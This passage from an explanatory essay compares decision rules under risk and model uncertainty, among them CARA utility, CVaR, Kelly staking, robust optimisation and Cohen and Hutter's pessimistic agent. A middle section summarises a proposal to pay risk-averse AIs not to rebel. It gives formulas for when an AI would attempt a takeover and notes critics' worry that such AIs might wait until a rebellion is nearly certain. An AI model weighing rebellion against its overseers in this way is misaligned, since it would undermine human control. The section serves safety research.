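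where the sum starts at i = 2. The function r rises from 0 at a probability of 0 to 1 at a probability of 1. If r(p) = p, the score is the expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it, so the agent is cautious. The ambitious plan then scores −40 + 0.64 · 70 = 4.8 and the routine plan scores −10 + 0.81 · 20 = 6.2.

The rule allows choices that no utility function can explain. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, people first choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 · u($1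 million) is more than 0.10 · u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse inequality.

Suppose the two prizes have utilities of 10 and 20. With r(p) = p², the sure million scores 10 and the gamble scores 9.9, while the options in the second choice score 0.12 and 0.20. These scores reproduce the common pattern. Buchak holds that someone can reasonably care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across a whole gamble, as well as how good each outcome is.

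### Choosing by a quantile

An agent can also ignore averages and compare options by a single quantile, such as the median. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, defines the τ-quantile of an option as the smallest value z for which the chance of getting z or less is at least τ. The agent picks the option with the highest τ-quantile. A low τ makes the agent cautious. At τ = 0 the rule is outcome maximin, and at τ = 1 the agent compares only each option's best possible outcome.

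The routine plan's quantile rises from −10 to 10 at τ = 0.1, the ambitious plan's from −40 to 30 at τ = 0.2, and the extreme plan's from −100 to 1,000 at τ = 0.88. An agent that maximises the median (τ = 0.5) therefore chooses the ambitious plan. It would make the same choice for any chances of success within the plans' ranges. No other risk-averse rule here does this at a fixed setting.

The agent needs to know only how outcomes rank, not how far apart they are. Rostek therefore recommends the rule for outcomes that have an order but no natural numerical values, such as careers or letter grades, and for payoffs with extreme values that would dominate an average. Raising the extreme plan's prize from 1,000 to a trillion does not change the median agent's choice.

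The same feature can make the agent reckless. If the ambitious plan lost 40,000 instead of 40 when it failed, the median agent would still choose it, because the chance of failure would still be only 20%. Rostek warns against using the rule when the spread of outcomes matters and notes that it gives no reason to diversify. The rule is unrelated to quantilization, despite the similar name. A quantilizer picks at random from the top of a distribution over actions, while a quantile maximiser ranks actions by a single quantile of their outcomes.

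These are the plans' scores under each rule, with the choice in bold:

| Plan | CARA, a = 0.01 | CARA, a = 0.02 | CVaR, worst half | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 7.8 | **7.6** | **6** | **6.2** | 10 |
| Ambitious | **11.5** | 6.2 | 2 | 4.8 | **30** |
| Extreme | −87 | −94 | −100 | −84 | −100 |

### When the estimate hides the risk

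If the agent wrongly puts the extreme plan's chance of success at 0.99, the plan's certainty equivalent at a = 0.01 is about 360, so the agent takes it. Doubling a only reduces this to about 130. The plan's CVaR over the worst half of cases and its risk-weighted score are both about 978, and its median is 1,000, so agents using these measures take it too. All these rules respond to the spread of outcomes implied by the agent's estimate, which is very small here.

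Risk aversion helps against smaller errors. A risk-neutral agent prefers the extreme plan to the ambitious one once it estimates the chance of success at more than about 0.105. The agent with a = 0.01 prefers it only above about 0.67. This agent can therefore overestimate the extreme plan's chance of success by a fairly large amount without choosing it, because failure is bad enough to keep the plan's certainty equivalent low.

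It is less safe with the ambitious plan. If the true chance of success is 0.60, the bottom of the agent's range, the plan's certainty equivalent at a = 0.01 is about −4, so doing nothing would be better by the agent's own standard. Risk aversion also does not remove the optimizer's curse, as the portfolio tests showed for a method that penalises variance.

The probabilities of rare disasters are particularly hard to estimate, and CARA gives these disasters enormous weight. If the routine plan also had a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,400, its expected value would fall by less than 0.002, but its certainty equivalent at a = 0.01 would fall from 7.8 to about −75. CARA utility has no lower bound, so a small chance of a large loss can change the agent's choice. Its upper bound prevents promises of enormous gains from having the same effect.

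An agent that uses CVaR has a similar problem with data. In a record of 120 monthly returns, the worst 5% is six months and the worst 1% is about one. A more risk-averse agent looks at a smaller fraction of cases, so it bases its choice on fewer observations.

### Aversion to disagreement between models

All of these rules treat a chance of 0.12 the same way whether it comes from thousands of trials or from averaging two models that disagree. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005) separates the two cases. The agent calculates each option's expected value under each model m, transforms it with a concave function φ, and then averages across models using weights w(m):

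V(a) = Σₘ w(m) · φ( EVₘ(a) )

Because φ is concave, the agent dislikes options whose expected value varies a lot from one model to another. It can still be neutral about risk within each model, but it would be averse to that risk too if the utility inside each expected value were concave.

Suppose two models are equally likely. One gives the routine, ambitious and extreme plans success chances of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.04, and the other gives them 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. With φ(x) = −exp(−0.02x), the plans score as follows, once the scores are converted back into sure amounts:

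| Plan | Expected value, low model | Expected value, high model | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Ambitious | 9 | 23 | 16 | 15.5 |
| Extreme | −56 | 120 | 32 | −23 |

The agent takes the ambitious plan. If the extreme plan's chance of success were known to be 0.12, that plan would score 32 and the agent would take it instead. A CARA agent at a = 0.02 values the extreme plan at −94 whether or not the chance is known.

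The model also produces the common choices in Ellsberg's problem with the 90-ball urn. Suppose the number of black balls is equally likely to be 0 or 60, and the prize is worth 6. Bet I has an expected value of 2 either way, while bet II has an expected value of 0 or 4. Bet IV has an expected value of 4 either way, while bet III has an expected value of 6 or 2. The two bets in each pair have the same average, so an agent averse to disagreement takes bets I and IV.

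If φ is a straight line, the agent maximises expected value. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the rule approaches maximin over the models' expected values. The agent can choose a curvature between these extremes and, unlike a maximin agent, can give an implausible model a small weight.

But the agent must supply those weights and decide how curved φ should be. With the same form of φ but a coefficient below about 0.004 instead of 0.02, it would take the extreme plan. The rule also does not protect the agent if every model makes the same mistake. If one model gave the extreme plan a 95% chance of success and the other 99%, the rule would penalise the plan very little for their disagreement, even if both estimates were far too high. And because the agent's choices violate the sure-thing principle, it can, like a maximin agent, abandon its own plans or pay to avoid information.

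### Staking a fraction of one's wealth

Repeated bets show how much an error in a probability can cost an agent, and how much the agent can save by betting less. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of winning each of a series of even-odds bets. To maximise its expected wealth, it must stake everything every time. Its expected wealth then grows by 20% a bet, but it has only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets.

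John Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) proposed maximising the long-run growth rate instead. If the chance of winning is p and the agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth on each bet, the average growth in the logarithm of its wealth is

g(f) = p · ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

The growth rate g is greatest when the agent stakes a fraction f = 2p − 1 of its wealth. At p = 0.60, the agent stakes 20% of its wealth, which grows by about 2% a bet. Maximising g is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth, a concave function.

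Many bettors and investors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. For an agent that estimates p at 0.60, the growth rates are:

| True chance of winning | Growth per bet, full stake (20%) | Growth per bet, half stake (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.55 | about 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.52 | −1.2% | −0.1% |

If the estimate is right, staking half as much reduces growth by a quarter. If the true chance is 0.55, the full stake earns nothing over time, while the half stake is the best choice. For small stakes, growth falls to zero at about twice the ideal stake, so an agent that stakes the full amount loses money if it has overestimated its edge by more than a factor of two. With the half stake, it can overestimate its edge by a factor of almost four before losing money.

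Halving the stake in an even-odds bet has the same effect as halving the estimated edge, so it is a crude form of shrinkage. It needs no prior, like the ban on short selling in the portfolio tests. It also partly offsets the optimizer's curse, which affects any agent that searches for favourable bets.

The protection works only if the agent can scale its bet, but the agent cannot carry out half of the extreme plan and has only one chance to try it. Growth rates are also a poor guide for an agent that will make only a few bets, unless its utility is logarithmic.

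### From small gambles to large ones

Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) showed that concave utility cannot plausibly explain much caution about small gambles. Suppose that, at every level of wealth, someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If they maximise expected utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

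Someone with wealth w who turns down the small bet gets at least as much utility from their last $100 as they would from the next $110. If their utility is concave, a dollar at w + 110 is then worth at most 10/11 as much to them as a dollar at w − 100. If this holds at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar falls by at least 9% for every $210 they gain. After they gain $21,000, a dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was, so the rest of a huge prize adds almost nothing.

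A CARA agent with a = 0.01 shows the same effect in an extreme form. It rejects any even-chance bet that could lose more than about 69, however large the prize. Repeating a gamble does not make it more acceptable to the agent, because the certainty equivalent of several independent gambles is the sum of their certainty equivalents. The agent would still refuse the extreme plan if it could repeat it 1,000 times, with independent results and a true success chance of 0.12, even though it would be more than 99% likely to come out ahead.

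The usual reply is that people's caution over small bets comes from something other than concave utility, such as a particular dislike of losses. Transforming probabilities avoids Rabin's result for bets considered in isolation. An agent with r(p) = p² accepts an even-chance bet if the possible gain is more than three times the loss, so it turns down the $110 bet but would risk $1,000 to gain $3,100.

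But such an agent can be exploited. Suppose it holds the gamble from Allais's first choice, in which one of 100 tickets is drawn. Eighty-nine pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. The agent values the gamble at 9.9 and a sure million at 10, so it pays a fee of 0.05 to swap. Someone then tells it whether the drawn ticket is one of the 89. If so, the gamble would have paid $1 million anyway and the agent has wasted its fee. If not, the gamble now has a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which the agent values at about 16.5, so it pays another 0.05 to swap back. Either way, it ends up worse off than if it had never traded.

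Like the maximin agent, it could avoid this by choosing a complete plan at the start and keeping to it. An agent that maximises expected utility does not have this problem, no matter how risk-averse its utility function makes it.

### Paying AIs that dislike risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes risk aversion for a different purpose, which is to reduce the risk that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend will rebel to pursue them. Developers could pay such a system to cooperate, but if it were risk-neutral and had a 50% chance of seizing the universe's resources, they would have to offer it more than half of those resources. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to have something close to CARA preferences over money, computing power and other resources, so that a small payment is enough.

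Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability s and that developers would keep a promise to pay it x with probability c. A failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. Since CARA utility never exceeds 1, rebellion has an expected utility of at most s, while cooperation has an expected utility of c · (1 − exp(−ax)). The AI cooperates if

x > (1/a) · ln( c / (c − s) )

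With a = 0.01 per dollar, s = 0.50 and c = 0.51, the payment is about $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, this is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. At c = 0.90, the payment falls to about $81. An AI with a = 0.000001 per dollar is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, but at c = 0.51 it would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day.

Too much risk aversion is also dangerous. A very risk-averse AI might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of being paid $394. An AI with a = 0.01 would choose the payment, but it would steal if a were above about 0.07. Forethought argues that developers have a wide range to aim for between too little and too much risk aversion.

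Forethought prefers CARA to other kinds of risk aversion partly for features that look odd in a human. The ceiling on utility limits the appeal of a successful rebellion. The AI does not become bolder as it gets richer, and trainers can tell whether it has chosen correctly without knowing how much wealth it thinks it has. Nobody can exploit it the way they could exploit a risk-weighted agent. If the AI refuses a bet once, it also refuses any number of repetitions of that bet, so it will not reason its way to taking risks by considering the long run.

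The formula also implies that no payment is large enough if s is at least as large as c. Forethought accepts that very powerful AIs may be too confident of success to buy off, and hopes that developers can first pay weaker AIs to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe.

Critics argue that risk-averse AIs might wait until a rebellion is nearly certain to succeed. A risk-neutral AI might rebel too early and fail, and a failed rebellion would be more convincing evidence of danger than a confession the AI was paid to make. The proposal's defenders reply that an AI would rebel only if it had some real chance of success, so relying on early attempts means accepting that one may succeed.

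Another objection is that payment gets good work only to the extent that people can check it, and AI safety research is hard to check. Forethought's answer is to promise the AI a further payment, to be made once people can judge the work. If the AI thinks the promise has a 51% chance of being kept and would otherwise have a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, the sum is again about $394, or about $633 if the payment comes five years later.

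The proposal changes what an AI has reason to do given its estimates, but doesn't correct those estimates. An AI that wrongly thought a rebellion was 99% likely to succeed would rebel unless it was even more confident of being paid, just as the CARA agent takes the extreme plan when its estimated probability is 0.99.

### Training on small gambles

Developers can safely offer an AI only small gambles in training, so its risk aversion has to carry over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether it does. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100, using a CARA agent with a = 0.01 as the standard. They then tested it on prizes many orders of magnitude larger.

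A typical test question offers a large gamble that a risk-neutral agent would take and a safer one that the CARA agent would take. In one medium-stakes question, the model has $70,000 and can take one of two gambles. The first has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing the $70,000. The second has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing the $70,000. The expected value is about $679,000 for the first and about $14,000 for the second. The CARA agent takes the second because, at these stakes, a lower chance of losing everything outweighs any difference between the prizes.

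Zhang and colleagues used several training methods. These were the results when the stakes were astronomically high:

| Method | How it works | Share of safe, "cooperate" choices |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns from 1,000 worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | As above, but in 300 of the questions two or three options tie for best | about 70% |
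| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from 600 pairs of a CARA answer and a risk-neutral one | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers alter the model's internal activity while it answers | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from two other families. Risk aversion clearly carried over to some extent, but even with the best methods, the model chose something other than the safe option about 30% of the time. They conclude that this is not yet reliable enough for a failsafe. The questions were also hypothetical, so they do not show what a model would do if it had a real chance to seize resources.

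Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, examined whether models had learned a general attitude or just how to answer one kind of question. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four newer models to behave as if the description were always in front of them. The training left out menus of options with numerical probabilities, the format of the test. For comparison, they trained the same models with three of Zhang and colleagues' methods.

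They then changed the format, for example by putting the decision inside a longer task or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose as the CARA agent would in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46–57% for the models trained on the original format. On the two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. When models had to decide how much to bet instead of choosing from a menu, those trained with the earlier methods often staked the whole budget.

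The training also made all four character-trained models more likely to prefer immediate rewards. After training, the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

Some leading models are already mildly risk-averse without this training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued gambles at about 5% below their expected value at stakes of $10 and about 15% below at stakes of $10 million. Qwen3 8B stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. Even the larger discount is far smaller than that of a CARA agent with a = 0.01, which would value an even chance of $20 million or nothing at about $69.

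## Robust optimisation and loss limits around a best estimate

The rules in this section fall between expected-value maximin, which ignores the agent's best estimate, and most risk-averse rules, which treat it as correct. Most of them start from a best estimate and limit what the agent can lose if that estimate is wrong by a certain amount. The agent must choose the limit, which may be a floor, a weight, a radius or a penalty.

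### A floor on the worst case

The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed an early compromise in *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (1952). The agent sets a floor F, the lowest worst case it will accept, and picks the option with the highest estimated value among those that meet it:

maximise EV(a) subject to min over p in C of EVₚ(a) ≥ F

Here C is the agent's set of probabilities and EVₚ(a) is the expected value of option a under distribution p.

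Suppose the floor on expected value is 0. The extreme plan could be worth −100, so it fails. The ambitious plan is worth at least 2, so it passes, and it has the highest estimated value of the plans that pass. An agent that can randomise will sometimes take the extreme plan to raise its estimated value, because the ambitious plan's lowest expected value is 2 above the floor. If it takes the extreme plan with probability x, its lowest expected value is 2 · (1 − x) − 100 · x, which reaches 0 when x is about 0.02. It therefore takes the extreme plan about 2% of the time and the ambitious plan otherwise, for an estimated value of 16.3.

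That 2% chance of the extreme plan raises the estimated value by only 0.3. The floor also holds only before the draw, because the extreme plan, if drawn, could be worth −100. An agent that wants the floor to hold after the draw too should take the ambitious plan.

Other floors give other mixtures:

| Floor on expected value | Best mixture | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | Extreme | 32 |
| −10 | 88% ambitious, 12% extreme | 17.9 |
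| 0 | 98% ambitious, 2% extreme | 16.3 |
| 2 | Ambitious | 16 |
| 5 | 60% routine, 40% ambitious | 11.2 |
| 7 | Routine | 8 |

Raising the floor by one unit lowers the estimated value by about 0.16 when the floor is below 2, and by 1.6 when it is between 2 and 7. An agent can calculate these rates before it commits to a floor, and they make 2 a natural place to stop. Ellsberg's formula, which weights the worst case instead of setting a floor under it, also selects the ambitious plan for any confidence in the best guess between about 0.38 and 0.86.

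A floor can make the choice depend on tiny differences in the lowest probability considered possible. If the ambitious plan's chance of success could be as low as 0.57, rather than 0.60, its lowest expected value would be −0.1. An agent that cannot randomise would have to switch to the routine plan and give up half its estimated value. An agent that can randomise could get back above the floor by choosing the routine plan with a probability of only about 1%.

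### Weighing the worst case against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that an agent should look at both ends of the range. It scores each option as

α · (worst case) + (1 − α) · (best case)

where α, between 0 and 1, is its degree of pessimism. At α = 1 the rule is maximin.

When applied to the ranges of expected value, the rule picks the extreme plan if α is below about 0.49, the ambitious plan from there to about 0.74, and the routine plan above that. When applied to single outcomes, it picks the extreme plan for any α up to about 0.91 and doing nothing above that, so it never picks either of the moderate plans.

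Hurwicz's rule doesn't use the best estimate, so an agent that thinks the top of a range is very unlikely must still give it the full weight 1 − α. This leaves the agent open to Pascal's mugger. An agent with α = 0.9 scores the routine plan at 7.2. If paying the mugger has a worst case of −5 and an expected value of 1,000 at the top of the range, then paying scores 95.5. A floor above −5 on the worst case would stop this agent from paying.

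### A ball around the reference model

The agent can also derive its worst case from the best estimate itself. It takes its reference model q and considers every distribution p within a relative entropy of η from it. These distributions form a ball of radius η. The agent then scores each option by its lowest expected value in the ball:

min over p with R(p‖q) ≤ η of Σ p(x) · u(x)

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x. The rule requires a single number η instead of a separate range for each plan. The scores below use the same radius around each plan's estimated chance of success, with the choice in bold.

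| Radius η | Routine | Ambitious | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 | **32** |
| 0.001 | 7.7 | 14.7 | **16.3** |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | **11.9** | −16 |
| 0.05 | 5.9 | **6.5** | −65 |
| 0.1 | **4.9** | 2.3 | −92 |

The agent chooses the extreme plan only if the radius is below about 0.0012. It chooses the ambitious plan from there to about 0.059, and the routine plan from there to about 0.51. Above that, it does nothing.

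Since relative entropy is the average evidence per trial against q when p is true, n trials typically produce odds of about e^(nη) to one against q. Reaching odds of 20 to one would take about 2,500 trials at a radius of 0.0012, about 50 at 0.059, and about six at 0.51. An agent should therefore avoid the extreme plan if it could have missed an error that takes 2,500 trials to show up. Hansen and Sargent similarly recommend choosing the amount of robustness by asking how hard it would be to tell the alternatives from the reference model with the data available.

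### Penalising distance

Hansen and Sargent's best-known rule has no sharp boundary. An imaginary adversary may choose any distribution p, but the agent adds a penalty to the score that grows with the distance from the reference model:

min over p of [ Σ p(x) · u(x) + λ · R(p‖q) ]

A large λ heavily penalises the adversary for choosing distributions far from the agent's best estimate, so the agent stays close to that estimate. Lowering λ makes the agent more cautious.

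This rule turns out to be CARA in another form. To find the adversary's choice, set the derivative with respect to each p(x) equal to a constant, since the probabilities must sum to 1:

u(x) + λ · ln( p(x) / q(x) ) + λ = constant

Solving for p(x) shows that it is proportional to q(x) · exp(−u(x)/λ). The adversary makes bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely, by factors that grow exponentially with the stakes. Substituting this back gives the score

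−λ · ln Σ q(x) · exp( −u(x)/λ )

With a = 1/λ, this is the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent that trusts q completely.

With a = 0.01, and so λ = 100, the ambitious plan's success term is 0.8 · e⁻⁰·³ = 0.593 and its failure term is 0.2 · e⁰·⁴ = 0.298. The adversary therefore lowers the plan's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.593 / 0.891, or about 0.665. The plan's expected value is then 6.56 and the penalty is 4.98, which add up to 11.5, the same as the CARA score. The adversary lowers the routine plan's chance of success only from 0.90 to 0.88, but cuts the extreme plan's from 0.12 to almost nothing.

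An agent can thus use CARA either because it dislikes risk and trusts its probabilities, or because it is neutral about risk and fears that its probabilities are wrong. An observer who sees only its choices among such plans cannot tell which reason applies. Because the rule is a form of expected utility, the agent never abandons its own plans or pays to avoid information, which a maximin agent might do.

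The equivalence also limits what the rule can explain. In Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, a reference model with equal numbers of each colour gives bets I and II the same chance of winning the same prize. The penalised rule therefore scores them equally, although most people prefer bet I. The rule could reproduce their choice only if the agent stopped the adversary from changing the chance of red, which is known to be 1/3, but it would then no longer be equivalent to CARA.

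A penalty also limits the adversary less than a ball does. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,400, the adversary raises that chance to about 57% at a = 0.01, because the extra loss exceeds even the large penalty. With a ball of radius 0.05, the adversary could raise it only to about 0.6%. An agent that finds 57% absurd has a reason to prefer the ball.

### Doubting every model

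Hansen and Sargent's original rule starts from one reference model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend it to a set Q of models that the agent takes seriously, which they call structured models, and measure distance from the nearest one. An option's score is

min over p of [ Σ p(x) · u(x) + λ · min over q in Q of R(p‖q) ]

The distributions outside Q form what Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a protective belt around it, and they matter less the further they are from Q. Because the order of the two minimisations doesn't matter, the agent can calculate each option's CARA score under every structured model and keep the lowest score for each option.

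Suppose the agent's structured models are the low and high models from the example of aversion to disagreement. (The extreme plan has a negative expected value under the low model, so the agent rejects it in any case.) With λ = 100, the scores are:

| Plan | Expected value, low model | Penalised value, low model | Penalised value, high model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Ambitious | 9 | 3.4 | 20.3 |

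An agent that is sure one of its models is correct, and uses maximin over them, takes the ambitious plan, because its worst-case value is 9 and the routine plan's is 7. An agent with the same models that also fears they may all be misspecified takes the routine plan, because its value is then 6.7 and the ambitious plan's is 3.4. This second agent switches from the ambitious plan to the routine one when λ falls below about 250.

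Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule from axioms about two kinds of preference. The first ranks one option above another only if the former has the higher penalised value under every structured model. The agent can rely on such a ranking, but it often leaves options unranked, as it does here, where the low model favours the routine plan and the high model favours the ambitious one. The second kind ranks every pair of options, because the agent has to choose. The axioms require it to resolve disagreements between models cautiously, which leads to judging each option by its lowest score.

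An agent could combine the scores less cautiously. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) builds on this work and describes a general form, in which the agent first allows for misspecification around each structured model and then aggregates the results. A simple average of the two scores would favour the ambitious plan, at about 11.9 against 7.8. The agent would still allow for errors in each model but would no longer prepare for the worst model.

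### Limiting the chance of disappointment

The penalty and the ball are two of many ways to guard against a wrong estimate. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, give a reason to use a relative-entropy ball when the estimate comes from data. They focus on disappointment, which is the harm caused by the optimizer's curse and occurs when the chosen option's true expected value is lower than the agent predicted.

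An agent that predicts each option's value from its average in the data risks disappointment however much data it has. Even for a single option chosen in advance, the sample average is above the true value about half the time. Van Parys and colleagues instead require the probability of disappointment to shrink exponentially, roughly as e^(−rn) for n observations, at a rate r that the agent chooses and whatever the true distribution is. Predicting very low values for everything would meet this requirement, so they look for the least pessimistic rule that meets it.

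They prove that there is exactly one such rule. If f is the list of observed frequencies, the agent should score each option as

min over p with R(f‖p) ≤ r of Σ p(x) · u(x)

and pick the option with the highest score. The radius of the ball is the required rate.

The proof starts from the fact that, if p is the true distribution, the probability of observing frequencies further than r from p shrinks at least as fast as the required rate. Otherwise, p is inside the ball, so every option is worth at least its lowest value there. Because this bound holds for all the options at once, it also holds for the one the agent selects for its highest score. Having an unbiased estimate for each option does not give a guarantee that covers the selected one.

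For the second half, suppose that after some set of frequencies f, another rule gives an estimate higher than the lowest expected value in the ball. Some distribution just inside the ball then has an expected value below that estimate. If that distribution is the true one, the rule's estimate is too high whenever the observed frequencies are close to f, and the probability of such frequencies shrinks more slowly than required. Any less pessimistic rule therefore breaks the requirement for some possible true distribution.

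The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that there are finitely many possible outcomes, all of which the agent can list. The payoffs must vary continuously with the decision, and the set of decisions must be closed and bounded. The competing rules may depend on the data in almost any way, as long as their predictions vary continuously with the observed frequencies. The optimality is also asymptotic, meaning it concerns the rate at which disappointment shrinks as data accumulate.

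For a finite sample, Van Parys and colleagues show that the probability of disappointment is at most

(n + 1)ᵈ · e^(−rn)

where d is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes and r = 0.05, this bound is above 1 for 200 observations, so it guarantees nothing, but it falls to about 3% for 300. With ten outcomes, the agent needs more than 1,500 observations to get the bound below 5%. The true probability may be much lower than the bound.

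Van Parys and colleagues also measure distance in the opposite direction from Hansen and Sargent. They use R(f‖p), with the observed frequencies first, so their ball can include distributions that give some probability to outcomes the agent has not yet seen. Suppose a plan has succeeded in every recorded attempt. A ball of Hansen and Sargent's type around that record contains only the distribution in which success is certain. With r = 0.05, the ball that Van Parys and colleagues recommend also includes distributions in which the chance of failure is as high as about 5%. It still gives no probability to outcomes missing from the agent's list of possible outcomes.

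For a small r, the ball lowers an option's score by about √(2r) times the standard deviation of its payoffs. These standard deviations are about 6 for the routine plan, 28 for the ambitious plan and 357 for the extreme plan, so at r = 0.01 the reductions are about 0.8, 4 and 51. Because of the square root, doubling r increases the reduction by only about 41%.

Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2021), in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*, extend the theorem to data that are not independent, including some processes in which each observation depends on earlier ones. The agent must know the general form of the process, though not its parameters, and must have a summary of the data that keeps all the information about them. The probability that this summary is far from its usual value must shrink exponentially as data accumulate. The right measure of distance depends on the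 process, so a ball designed for independent draws may have the wrong shape for a record in which good and bad years come in runs.

These theorems show that the agent can trust its prediction for the robust choice, and that no rule offering the same protection could give a higher prediction. They do not show that the robust choice has the highest true expected value.

### A little robustness is cheap

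In many problems the agent chooses an amount, such as how much to invest, rather than one of a few fixed plans. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, show that a little robustness then makes the reward less variable while lowering its average only slightly. When the amount of robustness, δ, is small, the variance of the reward on new data falls roughly in proportion to δ, while the average reward falls mostly in proportion to δ². Sampling error adds other effects of order δ, but they shrink as the data grow.

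The non-robust agent chooses the amount with the highest estimated average. A smooth curve is flat at its peak, so a small move away from that amount barely lowers the estimated average. The variance is not at its minimum there, so the same move can reduce it substantially.

Suppose an agent chooses the scale x of an activity. The average reward is 10x − 5x² and the variance is 100x². The average is highest at x = 1.

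| Scale | Average reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 25 |

Reducing the scale by 10% lowers the average by 1% and the variance by 19%. Reducing it by half lowers the average by 25%, because each further reduction of the same size lowers the average by more than the one before. Staking half the Kelly amount works the same way.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim's result suggests that an agent unsure how much robustness to use should use at least some. But the result applies only if the agent can adjust its decision gradually. An agent that must choose one of the four plans outright can only keep the extreme plan or switch to another.

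### Planning for the worst credible model

The rules so far cover a single choice. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised AI agent that acts repeatedly, learns as it goes, and is designed to avoid disasters its designers did not think to describe.

The agent starts with a prior over a large collection of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. A larger β includes less probable models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

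In the earlier 40–60 mixture over the extreme plan's chance of success, the group contains only the more probable model if β is below 0.6, and the plan is worth 120. If β is 0.6 or more, the group also contains the model in which the plan cannot work, and the plan is worth −100. The agent chooses the group by a stated procedure, but each model still counts either fully or not at all.

Extreme pessimism can stop an agent from learning, because the agent never tries anything whose results it cannot predict. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. They give their agent a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It asks for help when the mentor would beat the agent's own worst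 case in that world by more than a random margin, or when that worst case is 0, the lowest possible reward.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks the mentor for help falls towards 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

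The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that the agent's models can detect, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E, so E will happen only if the mentor causes it first.

The proof relies on a doomsday model, which matches the true world exactly until E happens and gives a reward of 0 ever after. As long as E has not happened, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the doomsday model is always in the group. Causing E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent either finds something better to do or asks the mentor. If w is the true model's prior probability, the chance that the agent never causes E first is at least

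1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

This can require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β must be at least 0.9999995 for the formula to guarantee 95%. Letting the mentor act first for a while would raise the true model's probability. If that probability came close to 1, a β of 0.99995 would be enough.

The designers do not need to know what the disaster is, but they must trust the mentor not to cause one. The argument does not depend on E being bad, so the agent also avoids beneficial novelties unless the mentor introduces them. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent's calculations are intractable except with very simple models, and that they have no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Their proofs also assume that the true model is in the agent's collection. They therefore make the collection enormous, which deals with misspecification in theory but makes the calculations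 harder.

### Prediction sets

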